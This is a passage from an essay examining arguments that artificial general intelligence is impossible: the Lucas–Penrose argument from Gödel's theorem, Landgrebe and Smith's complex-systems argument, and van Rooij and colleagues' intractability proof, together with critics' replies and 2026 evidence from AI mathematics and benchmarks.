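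Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found a second argument in *Shadows of the Mind* more interesting. In this one, the mathematician only has to suppose that F captures her abilities, not know it. Since she trusts her own methods, she infers that F would then be sound, and so would F′, which is F with the supposition added as an axiom. G(F′) would therefore be true. But F′ contains the supposition and all her methods, so it should also be able to prove G(F′), and by Gödel's theorem it can't. She concludes that the supposition is false.

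Chalmers objected that the contradiction comes from assuming that we know our own methods are sound, since that assumption is contradictory by itself. Penrose answered that the contradiction disappears if the methods give verdicts only on whether programs run forever. He described a system that accepts its own verdicts of this kind as true without contradiction, but his example is not a computer. Gödel's second theorem prevents a consistent computer from proving that all its verdicts of this kind are true. So either mathematicians are not computers or they don't strictly know that their methods are sound, and the second argument doesn't establish which.

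### Mathematicians make mistakes

Alan Turing had already answered what he called the "mathematical objection" in the 1950 paper that introduced his test. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, recalls writing his own paper following Turing's. Turing pointed out that people also get answers wrong, and that catching out one machine is only a "petty triumph" over that machine, since another might know the answer. Lucas replied that the question was whether minds and machines are the same, not which are better. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist must name one machine and the critic must then find one thing it can't do.

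This is a fair defence of Lucas's thesis, but the critic can outdo the named machine only by knowing that it is consistent, and real machines may not be. A computer can follow its program perfectly and still print a falsehood, just as a brain can obey the laws of chemistry and still make a mistake in arithmetic. The full set of statements such a machine prints may contain contradictions, in which case Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it.

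A fallible machine that corrects its errors can escape Gödel's theorem, although Lucas thought it could not. Imagine a machine that announces, for each program, that the program runs forever, and withdraws the announcement if the program later stops. Every false announcement is eventually withdrawn and every true one stays, including the one about Loop. The theorem doesn't apply to the announcements that survive, because it covers only systems whose theorems a computer can list, and no computer can list these. Nobody could rely on the machine's latest announcement, but a mathematician who says that her errors are correctable in principle is also describing what would survive in the long run, not what she can guarantee today.

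Penrose replies to the point about errors by saying that his argument concerns an ideal, which is what people could in principle establish by mathematical understanding, given enough time to correct their mistakes. He grants that it may "seem not unreasonable" that actual mathematicians are computational while the ideal they strive for is not. But he asks how, in that case, they recognise the ideal well enough to approach it.

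Computers can approximate things they can't compute, such as Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence. Mathematicians might similarly approach the ideal of recognising all mathematical truth by catching particular errors in their proofs, without having any means of reaching it.

### The kind of AGI the argument would exclude

Lucas expected machines to outdo people in nearly all respects, and he called the question they can't answer "niggling". Even if every premise were true, the argument would rule out only a computer whose insight matches that of an idealised mathematician who corrects every error. OpenAI's definition of AGI doesn't require such insight, and neither does the standard that Hendrycks and colleagues use, which is a well-educated adult. A definition that covers every task humans can do would require it only if humans can recognise the Gödel sentence of a system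 that captures their own minds, which is the disputed premise.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* presents the argument as a threat to "strong artificial intelligence". The term here refers to the view that a machine could have the same cognitive abilities as humans, not to Searle's thesis.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to Penrose that everything a person ever says or does is finite, so some program could reproduce it. Penrose answered that a stored table of replies, like Block's, would be hopelessly large, and that someone with understanding would have to fill in the correct answers. He also expected that sensitive enough questioning would, in most cases, eventually expose a computer without genuine understanding. That prediction doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem, and tests of actual machines can count against it.

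The argument also applies only to Turing machines and their equivalents. Penrose holds that conscious thought depends on physical processes that no Turing machine can compute, and that physicists have yet to discover the theory that describes them. If he is right, engineers might one day build a device that uses the same processes, and it could have whatever insight people have. Lucas likewise allowed that a complicated enough construction of valves and relays might have a mind, though he would no longer have called it a machine.

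### Research mathematics in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and that it revised fourteen others.

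About 42 per cent of the main results have proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

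A Lean proof can still mislead if it proves something other than what its authors say. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't correspond to the written proof, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution.

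Outsiders have checked a later result much more thoroughly. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He chose the approach, and Claude, the company's AI model, supplied key steps. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof and confirmed that the code states the real problem, by comparing its theorem with the statement in Lean's standard mathematical library. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* mistakenly reported that nobody outside the project had confirmed that the code states the real problem.

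Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check showing that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. His account for human readers still rests on thirteen hypotheses that he has yet to prove in ordinary mathematical terms, so people can be confident that the conjecture is true before they understand why.

These results matter for performance definitions of AGI because they show that computers can do some of the work of research mathematicians. They don't show that one system can do the whole job, let alone other kinds of work. They also make Penrose's expectation about questioning harder to maintain, at least for mathematical questions.

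Lean proofs produced by computers neither support nor refute the argument from Gödel's theorem. Any statement with a Lean proof is a theorem of a formal system, so it can't be that system's Gödel sentence. The same is true of most human mathematics, since Feferman reports that the bulk of everyday mathematics can be formalised in relatively weak systems. A computer could therefore match working mathematicians on most of the problems they solve without the insight that Lucas and Penrose said it must lack.

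## The argument that minds cannot be modelled

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, agree with Lucas and Penrose that no computer will match the human mind. But they don't credit people with any special insight into mathematics. In their view the brain is a physical system that is too complex for anyone to describe adequately in equations, and a computer can do only what equations describe. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the second edition of a book from 2022, conclude that AGI is "for mathematical reasons impossible". In outline:

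1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a human organism living in a natural and social environment.
2. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
3. A computer can run only mathematical models.
4. So no computer can have human intelligence, and AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith defend the argument against its critics in their essay *Why machines will still not rule the world* (9 October 2026). They stress that the argument does not depend on limits in speed or hardware, because even a faster computer cannot run an adequate model of a system if nobody can construct one.

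An adequate model need not be perfect. Simon (2023), reviewing the book in *Dialectica*, explains that the model's predictions must be accurate enough for the task at hand. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist and can be useful. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare the best emulation of the mind a computer could achieve with a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather.

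### Intelligence and AGI in the book

The book defines AGI as a machine whose intelligence equals or exceeds that of humans, or one that copes with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do. The second condition concerns results, so a machine could meet it by any means.

In *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith use a narrower definition of intelligence, which comes from the philosopher Max Scheler, who wrote in the 1920s. They explain that an organism acts intelligently when, without training or trial and error, it suddenly does something that is new to it, suits a new situation and serves its goals. Crows can do this, but only in pursuit of goals they were born with. Humans also have "objectifying intelligence", the capacity for abstract thought that lets us plan submarines and survive in outer space.

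Much skilled work would not be intelligent in Scheler's sense. A surgeon repairing her five-hundredth hernia relies on training, and a machine that did the same could be doing economically valuable work, which is the kind of work OpenAI uses to define AGI. But some operations go wrong in ways she has never seen, and a machine that couldn't handle any of these would be a poor replacement for her. So Scheler's definition describes an ability that most kinds of AGI would need, though it excludes most of the work they would do.

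In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) use a standard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks that is much lower than human intelligence. It requires only that a machine move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to maintain life and reproduce. They argue that nobody can build a machine that meets even this standard, which would rule out an artificial moth as well as a machine with human intelligence.

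### Complex systems

They distinguish complex systems from complicated ones. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, but they class it with toasters and car radios as a "logic system", one whose behaviour people can capture in equations. Complex systems, in their sense, have seven properties that make this impossible.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Change** | New elements and new kinds of interaction can appear at any time | Someone coins a word |
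| **Element-dependent interactions** | Behaviour is irregular and experiments can't reproduce it | The stock market |
| **Force overlay** | Several forces act at once and may affect each other | A dieter's host offers her a chocolate éclair |
| **Non-ergodicity** | Observing the system for longer doesn't reveal a law | Children in a playground |
| **Drivenness** | The system uses energy and doesn't settle into equilibrium | An animal that has to eat |
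| **Context dependence** | The system behaves differently in different surroundings | A person among friends or strangers |
| **Chaos** | Nobody can measure the starting conditions exactly enough for prediction | The neurons in a brain |

The boundary between logic systems and complex systems is inconsistent across these texts. The chapter on Harris and the 2021 paper both list the solar system as a logic system, because gravity makes its motions predictable. The 2026 essay says that complex systems include "all of inanimate nature", which would include the solar system.

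Rapaport notices a more serious problem. The book comes close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough to make reliable predictions. On that definition, the premise that nobody can model complex systems is trivially true, but calling the brain a complex system assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. If the seven properties are the definition instead, the brain may well qualify, but Landgrebe and Smith still need to show that nobody can model a system with those properties. The 2026 essay tries to show this using ergodicity.

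### Ergodicity

Suppose some quantity X varies randomly over time. We can average it along a single history, or we can average it over all the histories that might have occurred. The process is ergodic with respect to X if the two averages agree in the long run:

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average over a period of length T as T grows without limit, and E[X] is the average over all possible histories. In a sealed container of gas, for example, following one molecule for long enough gives the same average speed as measuring all the molecules at one moment.

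Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite case with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 over two rounds. This is equivalent to a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, in each round, so she loses about 5 per cent a round.

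Both figures are correct. If many people start with £100 each and play two rounds, a quarter of them end with £225, half with £90 and a quarter with £36. The average is £110.25, although three-quarters of the players have lost money. After a hundred rounds the expected average is about £13,000, while a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 pence. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average, and any given player is very unlikely to be one of them.

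This is a good warning against using an average over many people to predict what will happen to one person. It doesn't show that non-ergodic processes can't be modelled, because we have just modelled one. The rules of the gamble never change, so a program given the results of enough rounds could estimate the two factors and their probabilities, then calculate everything in the last two paragraphs. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this particular process has a regular pattern, but say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. If so, something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model, such as rules that keep changing without a pattern.

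### What past data can guarantee

The essay's next step is about machine learning. Training adjusts a model f to make few mistakes on n examples, each consisting of an input x and the correct output y. Its average error on the examples is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the loss ℓ measures how bad each mistake is. What the user cares about is the expected error on cases the model will meet later:

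R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Given enough examples, the average error on them is a good estimate of this expected error if later cases come from the same distribution. Suppose a café trains a program to predict its daily sales from two years of receipts, and then the office block next door closes. The program may predict the following month's sales badly, even if it fitted the receipts very well. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life always changes in this way, so no sample of past behaviour is adequate.

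They treat this change of distribution as a consequence of non-ergodicity, but a process can be non-ergodic without its distribution changing. Suppose many people each toss a coin once and write the result on every page of a diary. Some diaries will contain only "heads" and others only "tails", so the average along one diary differs from the average over all diaries, and the process isn't ergodic. Yet the probability of finding "heads" is one half on every page, so the distribution never changes. A program can also learn some changes of distribution. For example, ice-cream sales rise every summer, and a model trained on several years of receipts can allow for that.

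Landgrebe and Smith are right that a program's low error on past data doesn't guarantee low error in future if the future may differ from the past without limit. But a limited change can raise the error rate only by a limited amount. If 5 per cent of the total probability moves to new cases, for example, the rate can rise by at most 5 percentage points. They would have to show that the changes a working machine meets are usually too large for it to handle, and this doesn't follow from the claim that some change always occurs.

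The lack of a guarantee also doesn't prove that a program will fail. The café's program might do badly for a month and then adjust to the new receipts, much as the owner would. The owner has no guarantee of success either. The 2021 paper goes further and predicts that a program trained on recorded conversations "will therefore fail", if not in the next conversation then in one soon afterwards, and in a way that no human would. That prediction has held up poorly. The paper also calls a program capable of the spontaneous replies people make over a longer conversation "unreachable", but some researchers now think that language models have passed the Turing test.

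### Fixed programs in a changing world

Defenders of neural networks often appeal to the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can approximate it.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems show only that such a network exists, and that training on finite data may never find it. They are right, so the theorems can't show that AGI is achievable.

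They add that the theorems apply only to a fixed function, whereas in a changing world the relation between situations and good responses isn't stable. This is less convincing, because a fixed rule can produce changing behaviour. A lawyer who always looks up the current law follows the same rule before and after a reform, but gives different advice. In Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, an agent is also a single fixed rule, but the rule's input includes the agent's whole history, so its actions can change as it learns. A language model with fixed parameters can still follow an instruction it has never seen before.

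### The argument from physical brains

Many people think AGI must be possible in principle because brains are physical. This argument relies on a stronger assumption than the Church–Turing thesis, which is only about what someone could work out by following exact instructions. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This is now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Deutsch showed that a Turing machine can't satisfy it for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so his universal machine is a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can still approximate a quantum computer as closely as required, though it might take impractically long.

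As Landgrebe and Smith set it out, the argument runs:

- The brain is a finite physical system.
- Physical laws govern how its state changes.
- A universal quantum computer can simulate such changes to any accuracy.
- So there is no barrier in principle to simulating a brain.

In quantum mechanics, the change in an isolated system over a time t is given by

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

Here i is the square root of −1, ħ is a physical constant, and H is the Hamiltonian, which represents the system's energy, including how its particles interact. Applying U(t) to the system's initial state gives its state at time t.

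Landgrebe and Smith call themselves strict materialists and accept that brains are physical. They point out that the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is an unproved conjecture about physics. Their main answer is that the calculation needs H and the starting state. For a brain, that would mean describing about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a description or any way to make the measurements.

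This answer refutes the view that engineers can learn how to build AGI from the physics of brains, because a simulation that nobody can set up has no practical use.

They also object that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history and wouldn't predict what happens in an open environment. A brain doesn't predict this either. If the simulation received signals from cameras and microphones, it could respond to an unexpected event as the person would, which would be enough for AGI by the book's definition.

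### Obtainable models and mathematical impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith's claim changes in the exchange about physics. According to Rapaport, the book uses "mathematical impossibility" to mean that a problem has no solution "for a priori reasons of mathematics", and gives the halting problem as an example. No program can solve that problem, however much its programmer knows. In the 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith instead claim that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions of a complex system, which they call "in-practice unobtainability". They say they don't claim that the system's dynamics are "uncomputable once known".

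These are very different obstacles. Someone who has forgotten the combination of a safe can't write a program that prints it, but such a program exists and is one line long. If the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is true, a program that behaves like a human brain exists in the same sense, and no theorem could prove that it doesn't. Landgrebe and Smith blur the distinction again in the same part of the essay when they write that processes which cannot be mathematically modelled "are not computable". A process is computable if some program computes it, whether or not anyone ever finds that program.

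Rapaport made much the same complaint about the first edition. He distinguishes an "epistemic cannot", meaning that no currently known method can model complex systems, from a "logical cannot", meaning that no such method could exist. He finds that the book asserts the logical claim but supports it with evidence for the epistemic one. A proof of logical impossibility would normally assume that the method exists and derive a contradiction, as in the proof about the halting problem, but the book contains no such proof.

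Landgrebe and Smith have made the concession themselves in places. In their 2021 paper, they say nobody can engineer an intelligent agent "using the mathematics which exists today", but allow that future methods might succeed if mathematics and physics were fundamentally transformed. When the first edition of their book appeared, Smith said overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of the calculus, and added that "we are not holding our breath", in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the* (2022).

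The book argues that no such revolution will come, since great physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, thought it impossible. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined the calculus either. Experts' pessimism is some evidence for a forecast of what mathematicians will achieve, but it can't be part of a proof.

The book also compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but the comparison fails at an important point. A perpetual motion machine would break known physical laws, and nobody has ever seen one. Human intelligence, however, exists and, if Landgrebe and Smith are right about materialism, breaks no physical laws. They doubt whether people can produce it by writing or training programs.

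The 2026 essay concludes that the human mind probably cannot create the mathematics required, even with the help of optimisation algorithms such as those that train language models. This might be true, but it is a judgement about what human beings will manage to discover, so "mathematically impossible" is the wrong name for it.

### Coping without a complete model

The argument also depends on the claim that a machine must contain an adequate model of a complex system to be generally intelligent. Rapaport quotes the book as saying that "the only way" to engineer human-level intelligence is to create a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system. He objects that AGI researchers want machines with similar abilities, not a copy of the brain, and that an imperfect model may be enough. He compares the book's reasoning to arguing that we cannot reach the Moon because the only way there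 is by ladder and no ladder is long enough.

Landgrebe and Smith have replied that their argument doesn't depend on perfection, and that we have no idea how to emulate even a foraging parrot at any level of exactness. That answers the charge about perfection, but it doesn't explain why a machine has to emulate an animal. AlphaZero plays better chess than a grandmaster, and its builders made it without a model of a grandmaster's brain.

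Simon distinguishes two arguments that AGI requires such a model. One is that people cope with complex systems, such as the weather and the stock market, and that a machine could do so only by modelling them adequately. Simon asks what "cope" means. People don't predict market crashes reliably, and our best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. So humans don't cope if coping requires an adequate model of the whole system, and if it requires less, a machine might manage with less too.

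The other argument is that nobody could emulate the brain because it is complex. Simon replies that copying a particular system is different from producing another of the same type. Meteorologists can't predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. Someone who hoped to live forever as a computer program might need a faithful copy of their own brain, but AGI requires only human-level intelligence, so an engineer building it wouldn't need to reproduce the 10²⁶ particles of any actual brain.

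The book also argues against approximate models because their results "deviate exponentially from reality". This is a good reason to distrust long forecasts. If an error doubles every hour, after a day it will be nearly 17 million times as large. But an agent that acts in the world can keep observing it and correcting its estimate. If it does this every minute, the error grows by only about 1 per cent between corrections. Drivers stay on the road in this way without predicting the whole journey. Rapaport makes the related point that the book requires self-driving cars to have a reliability that only mathematical proof could provide, although human drivers have never had it.

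Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain can respond suitably to unpredictable events "without any preparation", and they call this intelligence. So at least one physical system, the brain, copes with a changing world without a complete mathematical model of it. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that brains cope because they are complex systems themselves, and that only complex systems can.

Simon considers this answer and doubts that computers lack the relevant complexity. One of his examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules and produce widely varied patterns. Another is neural network training, in which the parameters keep changing and the process can get stuck in different places depending on its history. Landgrebe and Smith respond that programs like these only mimic some of the outputs of a complex system. Even if that is so, their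 definition of AGI includes any machine that copes as well as people do, and a program that mimicked enough of the outputs of human intelligence would satisfy it.

### The benchmark evidence

In the 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith also try to explain away the rising scores of language models on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare them. Their main example is SWE-bench, which consists of 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to fix each problem, and it succeeds if its fix passes the project's own tests. Leading systems scored nearly 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked.

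In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting those scores. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that one can infer little about ability from the scores.

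Memorising a solution makes a model's score too high, but many of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low. The audit shows that the benchmark is unreliable, but doesn't by itself show that it overstated the models' ability.

Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark designed to make memorised answers less useful. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it when it was released, compared with over 70 per cent for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. They call the contrast "striking", though they admit that the new tasks were also longer and harder.

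By the time they wrote this, the figure was badly out of date. OpenAI had reported in July 2026 that scores on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3 per cent, and that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. The broken tasks support their complaint about the quality of benchmarks, but they can't explain the rise. Even if a system got undeserved marks for every broken task, it must have solved about 50 of every 70 sound tasks, or 72 per cent, to score 80. That is three times the score the essay cites. Some of those solutions may also have leaked into training data.

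The essay also cites outages at Amazon in March 2026 as an example of what happens when companies use code written by language models. It concedes in a footnote that such models are "very effective and efficient" at software engineering if people review their output carefully. The need for review does limit the models' autonomy, but companies also review code written by human programmers.

Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that flawed benchmarks don't prove their thesis, since a bad test can't show that an ability is absent. They predict that better tests, constantly renewed with material developers have never seen, will show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this prediction is already false. Almost any long request a user types is a sequence of words no one has written before, and in 2025 models from OpenAI and Google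 DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on that year's new International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and that their claim is about open-ended situations, where the rules may change. ARC-AGI-3, a test in which systems must work out unfamiliar environments for themselves, comes closer to what they ask for, but each environment still runs on a program that someone wrote. A fairer trial would be months of ordinary work among people whose plans and habits keep changing. If machines kept failing at this work while their scores on fixed tests rose, Landgrebe and Smith would have good evidence for their forecast.

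## The argument that human behaviour cannot be learned from data

Penrose holds that human thought is not a computation any Turing machine could perform, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that it is too complex for anyone to model. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) assume, by contrast, that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. They argue that nobody could find this program, or even a very poor approximation, by training a machine on examples of human behaviour. They offer a proof that the task is intractable, and conclude that it is false to call AGI inevitable in the foreseeable future.

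Their main worry is about cognitive science. They think psychologists learn nothing about the mind by treating trained systems as models of it, and they call such systems "decoys". But if the proof is sound, it also matters to anyone who hopes to reach AGI by training machines on human data.

### The engineer's task

The argument concerns a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, whose working conditions are far better than any real engineer's. Ingenia can draw examples at will from a distribution D of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it, both written as strings of noughts and ones. The situations are up to n digits long, so n measures how complex they can be. The data contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including those not yet invented.

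Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation s, so |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The program has to beat chance by a "non-negligible" margin ε(n), meaning at least 1/n^d for large n, where d is some fixed number. The learning method doesn't have to work every time, but its probability δ(n) of producing such a program must also be non-negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning.

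Suppose 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like in each situation, so random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and both ε and δ are 1/n², the method has to find, once in 10,000 attempts, a program that succeeds 1.01 per cent of the time, which is far too rarely to pass for a person.

Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard this low on purpose. If Ingenia can't meet it with perfect data, they reason, real engineers can't meet a higher one with messy data. They also assume that every candidate program runs quickly, so any difficulty must lie in finding the right one.

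They call a method tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Their result, the Ingenia Theorem, is that no tractable method solves AI-by-Learning.

### The proof

The proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could use it to quickly solve another problem that computer scientists already have reason to think has no fast solution.

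That other problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw samples (x, y), where x is a string of n digits and y is a single digit, and receives a size limit k along with a promise that one of two things is true:

- **Perfect**: some efficient program of length k or less always predicts y correctly from x.
- **Chance**: no program of length k or less, however slow, is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

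The solver has to determine which case holds. The extra term in the Chance case is tiny. If c is 1/2 and n is 10,000, the term is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

These two cases are hard to tell apart, even though they are so different. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that distinguishing them is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP.

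The reduction then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, set K equal to k, and let M learn from the samples.
3. Test the program that M returns on fresh samples, and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program beats a coin toss by a non-negligible margin, answer "Perfect". Otherwise answer "Chance".

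In the Perfect case a good short program exists, so M will eventually return one that beats chance. M is run repeatedly because it may succeed only occasionally. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the chance that 500 attempts all fail is less than 1 per cent. In the Chance case no such program exists. Every step takes polynomial time, so M would give a fast solution to an NP-hard problem.

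This is a contradiction only if NP-hard problems have no fast solutions. The procedure makes random choices, as does Hirahara's own reduction, so the proof has to assume NP ⊄ BPP, which means that fast algorithms that make random choices and are rarely wrong can't solve every problem in NP. The assumption implies P ≠ NP, and as Guerzhoy notes, both are widely believed but unproven. When van Rooij and colleagues call the task "provably infeasible", they mean infeasible if this conjecture is true. Most results about intractability depend on the same condition, and it isn't the argument's weakest point.

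### One letter for two distributions

The main objection to the second step of the reduction comes from Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, a 2024 preprint published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Ingenia's task is described with D as the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but in the reduction D is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, so long as a computer can sample from it efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour very well could still be useless on these other distributions, in which case the reduction would fail.

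The proof does work if M has to learn from every efficiently sampleable distribution. But then it shows only that some efficiently computable functions can't be learned efficiently from examples, which, as Guerzhoy points out, has been known since Leslie Valiant's work of 1984. It doesn't follow that human behaviour in particular can't be learned this way.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to human beings, so "human behaviour" could be replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. The proof would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, although a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The same reasoning would make even a simpler task intractable, that of learning to tell dark images from bright ones, where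 an image counts as dark if its average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program could learn this by averaging the brightness of each example and looking for the dividing line.

A well-known example of this kind of gap in computer science is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which involves deciding whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, but a fast method always works if every condition involves only two variables. Showing that a particular SAT problem is hard therefore requires examining that problem, not just citing the difficulty of SAT in general.

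The objection also undermines the claim that Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. Perfect data and a low standard make it easier, but the proof also requires Ingenia's method to work on distributions that have nothing to do with people, which no real engineer needs. Van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that the task is easier on balance.

Restricting D to human behaviour wouldn't have fixed the problem. The paper assumes that there is a program that behaves like a person. There is then also a "learning method" that ignores the data and prints that program, and if K is large enough, it solves AI-by-Learning for human beings almost at once. Nobody knows how to write this method, just as nobody can write the program that prints a forgotten safe combination, but it exists, so a theorem that no fast method exists would be false. A useful theorem would have to cover a range of distributions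 wide enough that no built-in answer works for all of them, and narrow enough that an engineer couldn't rule out any of them as the human one. The paper doesn't describe such a range.

### The missing factor: inductive bias

A learner's success depends on how well its inductive bias, the patterns it favours, suits the data. The No Free Lunch theorem already implies that no bias suits all data, so the relevant question for Ingenia is whether some bias suits data on human behaviour.

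A lamp controlled by forty switches shows how much difference the bias can make. Suppose the lamp is on exactly when an odd number of the switches in some hidden group are on. There are about a trillion possible groups. A learner that assumes a rule of this type can treat each example as an equation and solve the equations together by Gaussian elimination. With three switches, if switch 2 alone leaves the lamp off, switch 2 isn't in the group. If switches 1 and 2 together turn the lamp on, switch 1 must be in the group, and if switches 2 and 3 together turn it on, switch 3 must be too. With forty switches, forty independent examples are enough to identify the group.

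A second kind of learner starts with a guess and improves it in small steps, as neural networks do in training. Any wrong group predicts the lamp correctly for exactly half of all settings, whether it differs from the right group by one switch or by thirty, so the learner gets no sign that it is getting closer. The forum post *The subset parity learning problem* states that no learner that works by such gradual adjustment can solve this problem in polynomial time. The first kind of learner solves it easily from the same data.

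Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional neural network, the design that succeeded on ImageNet. It detects the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs because a cat looks much the same in the left corner as in the right. Human behaviour has plenty of structure too. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people seldom utter strings of random letters. Guerzhoy accepts that inductive bias as such is not where the existing proof fails, but he argues that any repaired proof would have to show that no bias an engineer could build in would suit human behaviour.

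The example of the switches also gives pessimists some support. Today's language models learn by gradual adjustment, and there are simple rules that such learners can't find. Nobody has shown that important parts of human behaviour depend on rules like the one for the lamp, but if they did, present methods might be unable to learn those parts, however much data engineers collected.

The lamp example also shows how much the theorem depends on the size limit K. In Hirahara's Perfect cases, the short program that always predicts correctly computes a rule of this type. Hirahara notes that finding *some* rule that fits is easy by Gaussian elimination, but deciding whether a short program can express it is hard. Listing which switches belong to the group takes one digit per switch, and a much shorter description exists only if the group has a pattern, such as every third switch. An engineer with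 room for the full list could therefore predict these cases almost perfectly.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe K as the memory available to Ingenia, who can always buy more. But in the cases that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard, enough extra memory would make the learning easy. The NP-hardness in the proof therefore comes from a demand for very short programs, which people who build language models don't make. Learning could still be hard in general, since Hirahara notes cryptographic reasons to believe that some functions are unlearnable even with no limit on program length.

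### Attempts to repair the argument

Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij and the paper both attach weight to the requirement that a computer be able to sample from D efficiently. This requirement matters technically but doesn't make D resemble human behaviour much more closely, because a computer can efficiently produce endless gibberish that no person would say.

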